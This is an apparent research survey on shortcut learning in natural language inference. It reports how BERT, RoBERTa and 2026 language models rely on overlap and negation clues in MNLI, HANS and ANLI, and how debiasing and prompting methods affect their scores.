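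2. The program repairs faulty code, removes near-duplicates and tests whether each pattern is associated with a label. The association must also appear in a part of the sample that the first test did not use.
3. For each surviving pattern, the program checks whether the classifier gives the associated label too often when that label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of examples while trying to preserve the correct label, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as a shortcut.
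5. The rules divide the training data into groups, which the researchers use to debias the classifier.

The strength of an association is its odds ratio, which is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the sample, 53% of pairs with a negation in the hypothesis were contradictions, so the odds of contradiction were 0.53/0.47 ≈ 1.13. The odds ratio was 2.86, so the odds without a negation were about 0.39, which means about 28% of those pairs were contradictions.

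GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and the program selected ten. Nine passed the editing test on BERT and six on RoBERTa. The table shows five of the ten.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability after editing (points) | Shortcut in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
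| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| *There* or *is* in the premise, *no* or *none* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| *Always* or *every* in the premise, *never* or *no* in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The last pattern has the strongest association with a label but failed the editing test. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a model may ignore a strong clue. This evidence is weak because the test had only 27 pairs and the average change was almost as large as for negation. The edits also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change can overstate the effect of each. In a human check of 50 NLI edits, 45 clearly kept the correct label.

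The ten patterns all involve overlap, length, or negation and other absolute words, which researchers had already identified as biases in NLI data. GPT-4o's training data probably included descriptions of these biases, so finding them is not good evidence that UNMASK can find unknown ones. UNMASK also cannot find a bias in style or topic that a short piece of code cannot detect.

The best debiasing method for HANS combined product of experts with extra weight for rare combinations of label and pattern. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

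| HANS items | BERT, ordinary (%) | BERT, debiased (%) | RoBERTa, ordinary (%) | RoBERTa, debiased (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.4 ± 1.7 | 65.0 ± 4.4 | 74.5 ± 1.4 | 78.6 ± 0.6 |
| Non-entailment, lexical overlap | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 90.2 ± 3.4 |
| Non-entailment, subsequence | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 39.8 ± 6.8 |
| Non-entailment, constituent | 5.3 ± 0.9 | 34.7 ± 0.9 | 40.7 ± 4.4 | 55.2 ± 3.8 |

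BERT gained 12.6 points and RoBERTa 4.1, with improvements for all three rules. But BERT's results depended heavily on the random seed. With plain product of experts, its three scores on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap were 51%, 75% and 37%. Ravuru and Srivastava state that accuracy on entailment items stayed above 97%, but judging by the scores in the table, BERT's accuracy fell from about 99% to 93%.

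Much of the gain may not require such an elaborate search. With plain product of experts, UNMASK's patterns gave BERT an average of 63.8% on HANS. A simple list of the ten words most closely tied to a label gave 60.5%, though that comparison used only one seed.

### Results beyond the targeted biases

The improvements are mainly in the targeted categories. Of these methods, only SMoA has results for the whole suite. Its scores on the three columns without a matching training set changed by +0.4 (LI-LI), +0.7 (LI-TS) and −2.3 points (ST). For the detectors, the best evidence comes from other datasets.

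Utama and colleagues tested models trained on MNLI on four other NLI datasets. With confidence regularisation, their weak detector improved accuracy on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. A model built specifically for overlap improved accuracy on two and lowered it on the other two. General detection therefore seems less likely to reduce accuracy on other datasets, but its average gain was only 1.1 points.

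UNMASK brought almost no improvement on SNLI. BERT scored 80.1% with ordinary training and 80.0% with the method that did best on HANS, and RoBERTa rose from 84.3% to 84.4%. On ANLI, both networks still scored between 23% and 32% with plain product of experts, below the roughly one-third expected from guessing.

The gain was clearer on neutral MNLI pairs that contain a negation, where BERT's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.2% and RoBERTa's from 71.3% to 77.0%. However, negation was one of the targeted patterns, and this group has only 87 items.

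The best way to use the detected patterns also varied by task. On a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 64.7% for the method that had done best on HANS. On MNLI, retraining only the final layer lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%.

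## What do these tests show about current language models?

A large language model can label NLI items from instructions and at most a few examples in the prompt, so unlike BERT and RoBERTa, it does not need to be trained on a biased dataset first. Nobody appears to have published scores on the full Liu suite for the frontier or reasoning models of 2026, but several groups have used parts of it or built similar tests.

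### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight language models on Shortcut Suite, a collection of six tests. Three consist of HANS items, one for each rule. The other three alter MNLI items. One adds a tautology with a negation, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis. Another repeats a tautology such as "red is red" five times at different positions, and the last rewrites the premise in the style of the Bible.

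Each model answered both directly and after reasoning step by step, in each case with and without three examples in the prompt. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy without examples. For the HANS rules, it covers only the non-entailment items.

| Test | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MNLI items | 85.6 | 81.3 |
| Lexical overlap | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Subsequence | 73.5 | 61.3 |
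| Constituent | 80.0 | 94.0 |
| Negation | 54.3 | 58.3 |
| Position | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| Style | 70.0 | 69.3 |

Adding the negation lowered GPT-4's score by 31 points. GPT-4 answered "contradiction" more often, as a model would if it treated *not* as a sign of contradiction. The older networks in the original stress tests had mostly shifted towards answering "neutral".

Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts, but their GPT-4 results are mixed, with a large gain on the constituent rule and a large loss on the subsequence rule. They also cite Llama 2 13B, whose accuracy on the constituent non-entailment items rose from 0.8% to 41.7%. But its accuracy on the matching entailment items fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so its average stayed at about 48%. The model no longer answered "entailment" almost every time, but it was no better at distinguishing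 the two kinds of item.

Newer models have since replaced all eight.

### Later scores on parts of the Liu suite

Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, came closest to running the suite on large language models. They gave each model eight SNLI examples in the prompt and tested it on HANS, PI-SP and the stress tests. RoBERTa-large, which Liu and colleagues trained on MNLI, is included for comparison.

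| Model | IS-SD (HANS) | PI-SP | ST |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on MNLI | 80.0 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9 | 80.7 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

Without any training on MNLI, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than RoBERTa-large on HANS and the stress tests, and about as well as it did on PI-SP. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4o and Gemini answered samples of up to 500 items and the two projects may have mixed the stress tests differently. Some PI-SP labels are doubtful, which limits how high any model can score, but they can't explain the whole shortfall, since a different prompt raised GPT-4o's score to 83.8%.

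Scores on ANLI, whose writers set out to fool trained models, have also risen. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that even the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, scored no higher than 70% on the hardest round. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured an average over all three rounds of 75.2% for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B and 77.9% for Grok 4.7, compared with 56.1% for a RoBERTa-large trained partly on ANLI.

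MNLI has less room for improvement. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama model had supposedly got wrong and found some ambiguity about the right label in every one.

### Taking out the nouns

High scores on MNLI do not show how a model reaches its answers, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested models after removing information that a reader would need. For example, without nouns, the premise "The museum opens at nine on weekdays" becomes "The opens at nine on", and the hypothesis "The museum never opens before noon" becomes "The never opens before". A reader can no longer tell what the sentences mean, but *never* still suggests contradiction.

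They ran such tests on four open models (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and four that they reached through online services (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated how much of its above-chance performance each one retained:

R = 100 × (score after removal − chance) / (original score − chance)

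With three labels, chance accuracy is 33.3%. RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% without nouns, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%. A high figure is a bad sign because it means much of the benchmark can still be solved after the sentences have lost most of their content.

Raw accuracy can make this figure too low, because damaged sentences push language models towards a single answer. Muse Glimmer gave the same answer to 96% of MNLI items when their nouns were removed. Subtracting each answer's average score over all items before choosing the highest corrects for this. Suppose a model's log-probabilities average −0.5 for neutral, −2.0 for entailment and −2.5 for contradiction, and on one item they are −0.7, −1.2 and −2.6. The raw answer is "neutral". After subtraction, the scores are −0.2, +0.8 and −0.1, so the answer becomes "entailment", the only label that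 scores above its average on this item.

The correction needs no labels and can change the result substantially. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained 22% on MNLI by raw accuracy and 49% after correction. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports a similar effect on intact ANLI items, where correcting the answer scores brought Qwen3.5-9B to 63.8%, against 33.7% in a control with shuffled labels.

The table shows the results without nouns. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 returned no answer scores, so their figures are uncorrected.

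| System | MNLI, intact (%) | MNLI, retained (%) | ANLI, intact (%) | ANLI, retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
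| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every system that answers directly retained 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Since a fine-tuned RoBERTa and seven quite different language models all show this gap, it probably comes from the datasets. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show.

Results for other kinds of words suggest that some of MNLI's clues are in the adverbs, which in standard tagging include *not* and *never*. When only nouns and verbs remained, the four open models retained 30% to 38% on MNLI. Putting back the adverbs added 19 to 24 points on MNLI but no more than five on ANLI.

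As with Tsuchiya's blanked premises, none of this proves that a model relies on such clues when the sentences are intact.

### Memorisation or clues?

MNLI has been online since 2017, so a language model might recognise a damaged item that it saw during pretraining. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of this in three ways:

- They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen3.8 to guess it. The model recovered 29% of the words in MNLI and between 27% and 34% in the three ANLI rounds, once they excluded words that it could copy from the other sentence.
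- They measured how probable each item's rarest words were to a model. For OLMo 3 32B, the most familiar text was in the first two ANLI rounds, whose premises come from Wikipedia.
- They searched OLMo's public training data for sequences of 13 words from the items. About 72% of premises in the first ANLI round appeared there, compared with 21% in MNLI. Long hypotheses appeared at most 4% of the time in either dataset.

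If memorization explained the results, removing nouns should have hurt performance less on ANLI than on MNLI. Of 80 comparisons between items whose premises were in the training data and items whose premises were not, seven showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions.

The search could find only exact copies, and it covered the data for OLMo 2, an earlier version of the model. The other developers have not released their data. But Madaan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with two Llama-style models that they trained themselves. The models' scores on NLI benchmarks did not depend on overlap with the training data.

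The evidence for clues is stronger, though it varies between models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided MNLI into items that a simple hypothesis-only classifier solves and items that it doesn't. When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the solved items than on the unsolved ones. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as *not* and *no*, it lost more on the solved items. Qwen3.8 and the smaller OLMo model behaved the same way. But GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the solved items when the nouns were missing, and Mistral Large 3 showed no difference.

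### New items that no model had seen

To rule out memorization altogether, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote hypotheses in two styles. The prompts for the first style used MNLI's original instructions and examples from MNLI. The instructions for the second style forbade the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labelled the items without knowing the intended answers, and only items whose labels all matched the intended answer stayed in the set.

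This produced 368 items: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 without the usual clues and 52 that paired earlier and later versions of Wikipedia sentences. The hypothesis-only classifier, trained on MNLI, scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items, 41.9% on those without the usual clues and 54.3% on MNLI itself. The model-written imitations therefore carry stronger clues than the original, much as Proebsting and Poliak found when GPT-4 imitated SNLI.

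The table gives the range of above-chance performance that the models retained.

| Words left in the sentences | MNLI style (%) | Clue-free (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

All eight models retained more accuracy on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were removed, by margins of 4 to 25 points. When only nouns and verbs were kept, all seven models that took this test retained less on the MNLI-style items. Clues in the function words explain both results, because removing the nouns leaves those words in place, while keeping only nouns and verbs removes them. The items were new, so the models could not have memorized them.

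The models scored at least 93% on the intact clue-free items, which confirms that they can draw the inference without the clues. MNLI cannot distinguish a model that does so from one that relies on the clues.

The size of these effects is uncertain because most items had a single annotator, none of the volunteers was a native English speaker, and the clue-free hypotheses were longer. Missing words may affect longer sentences differently, whatever clues they contain.

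### A model that reasons before answering

Grok 4.7, the only system in the experiment that always reasons before answering, was the exception on the older benchmarks. It did better on intact ANLI than on intact MNLI, and when the nouns were removed it retained nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Every other system retained at least 1.5 times as much on MNLI as on ANLI.

This result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task. Its 43% retained performance corresponds to an accuracy of about 50% without nouns. The margin of error is nearly five points of accuracy, or about 13 points of retained performance. The missing correction also matters, because uncorrected scores made DeepSeek's retention on MNLI appear to be less than half its actual value, and the same could have happened to Grok.

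On the new items, Grok followed the general pattern, retaining 50% on those written in MNLI's style and 42% on those without clues. Reasoning therefore does not seem to stop a model from using such clues when little other information is left.

Reasoning does help with complicated syntax, which HANS tests in a simpler form. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the hard questions about very deeply nested sentences from 18.0% to 58.8%. Those sentences are far more complicated than anything in the Liu suite, and the result is more than a year old.

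### Does robustness come with capability?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that better models become robust anyway, which would make tests like these matter less. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each question came in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrases, extra spaces, different examples or a different amount of randomness in the output. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers were the same.

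Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where the models were 95% to 97% accurate, they were consistent on 81% to 94% of questions. High accuracy alone doesn't explain this consistency, because a model with 96% accuracy that made independent errors on each version of a question would get all 24 versions right only 0.96²⁴ ≈ 38% of the time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that measuring robustness may become less necessary as models master a task.

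The argument does not transfer easily to dataset bias. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the words overlap would give the same answer with any spacing and most paraphrased instructions, so it would appear robust on this measure. Ashury-Tahan and her co-authors say that their conclusions may not extend to strong adversarial attacks.

The high correlation also comes from pooling very easy and very hard datasets. The Liu suite's average similarly tracked MNLI accuracy across very unequal models. Models with similar accuracy could still differ, as the equally accurate BERT models did on HANS. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy on a set of yes/no questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller one on 56%.

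Large language models generally score higher than RoBERTa on HANS and ANLI without any special debiasing. But a model's accuracy on a standard test such as SNLI doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on an adversarial one. In Honda and Oka's results, Gemini 2.0 Flash was less than three points behind Gemini 1.5 Pro on SNLI but 14 points behind on HANS.

*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) reports another exception. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate on SNLI than on MNLI, but replacing words with emoji lowered its accuracy by 4.9 points on SNLI and only 0.2 on MNLI. SNLI's premises are short photo captions, in which one word can carry most of the meaning.

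### Negation in the models of 2026

Negation is an old problem for language models, and whether greater capability has solved it depends on the task. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict form of NLI with simple sentences about named people and places. If the premise is "John did not visit PlaceA", "John visited PlaceA" is false, "John did not visit PlaceA" is true, and "John visited PlaceB" is undetermined.

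A model that treats *not* in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction would fail whenever both the premise and the hypothesis contain it. Qwen3-8B almost always got such items right. It still scored 98.9% when two irrelevant sentences were added to the premise. Adding or removing a negation in the relevant sentence affected its preference for "true" or "false" 37 times as much as doing so in an irrelevant one. But four of the seven small open models in the study scored below 60% on items where the premise and hypothesis described different events.

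Larger models still often fail when negation conflicts with a fact they have learned. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", and the models often answered "Madrid". On questions that each model had answered correctly without the negation, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. The rate ranged from 37% to 71% across all eight models. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

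The questions are odd, and a person reading quickly might also mistake one for a typo. Still, the dependence on confidence suggests that a strongly remembered answer can override the negation.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a mechanism for this in six small open models. Given "An animal that cannot fly is a", a model might continue with "bird" because *animal*, *fly* and *bird* often occur together. The models preferred the right continuation for 92% to 97% of prompts without negation but only 45% to 58% of negated ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

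Yet the negation nearly always shifted the models' preferences in the right direction. Attention in later layers of the network caused the errors by promoting the associated word. Blocking attention in those layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69%. The models had developed the shortcut during pretraining, before they learned any particular task.

The wording of a negation also affects models' accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same inference depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word *not*.

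### Where a prompted model's biases come from

A BERT model trained on MNLI learns to associate *nobody* with contradiction because MNLI examples containing the word are often labeled as contradictions. A prompted model has several other sources of bias, and the most important is probably its general knowledge. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls one such problem attestation bias, the tendency to predict entailment because the model takes the hypothesis to be true. For example, a model might predict that "The mayor of Lyon resigned" entails "Paris is the capital of France" because the second sentence is true, even though it doesn't follow from the first.

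In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, GPT-4o retained 37% of its above-chance performance on ANLI and 26% on MNLI when given only the hypothesis, although ANLI's hypotheses contain weaker word clues. General knowledge may also explain this result, because many ANLI hypotheses are about facts from Wikipedia that the model may simply know. On yes/no questions about biomedicine, where the wording of the question contains almost no clues to the answer, five models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without seeing the evidence.

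The examples in the prompt are another source of bias. When Yuan and colleagues added three ordinary MNLI examples to the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailment items fell from 83.8% to 38.7%, while its accuracy on the entailment items rose from 69.5% to 93.3%. Three examples are too few to teach a model detailed word statistics, but they can evidently shift it towards one answer.

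It is less clear why MNLI's word clues also help models that nobody deliberately trained on it. Some developers may have included NLI data in later stages of training. Or the clues may reflect how people usually write false sentences, a pattern that a language model would learn from ordinary text.

### Which debiasing methods still apply?

Reweighting and product of experts change what a model learns from labelled examples, so they cannot be used when a model is only prompted. They still apply to trained classifiers, such as the BERT models of Ravuru and Srivastava.

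Subtracting average answer scores works with a prompted model. Like product of experts, this method removes a bias term from the log-probabilities, but it does so at test time and subtracts the same amount for every item. It can therefore correct a general preference for "neutral" but not a reaction to overlap or negation. It also requires scores that some companies do not provide.

Honda and Oka changed the prompt instead. For each of their eight examples, GPT-4o wrote an explanation of why each of the three labels might be right. The model under test then had to do the same for a new item and choose the label with the most valid explanation.

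This raised GPT-4o's score from 77.9% to 83.8% on PI-SP and from 78.3% to 82.4% on the stress tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 73.1% to 85.4% on HANS. All three scores rose for both models, so neither showed any sign of one bias growing as another shrank, though the three tests leave out much of the Liu suite.

The worked explanations were necessary, because simply telling GPT-4o to consider why each label could be correct did no better on ANLI than ordinary step-by-step prompting. The method also lowered accuracy on ordinary items, with Gemini 1.5 Pro falling from 89.8% to 82.7% on SNLI. And it does not prevent mistakes caused by relying on general knowledge. Among 100 ANLI items that Honda and Oka checked, GPT-4o got seven wrong with the method that it had got right with a single explanation, and in three of those it had relied on facts outside the premise.

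Changing the training data matters again when someone fine-tunes a large model for NLI. *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) found that increasing the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 examples improved accuracy on similar data but did not make the models more robust. Choosing the examples more carefully helped on other datasets, and on MNLI the gains were largest for hard or ambiguous items.
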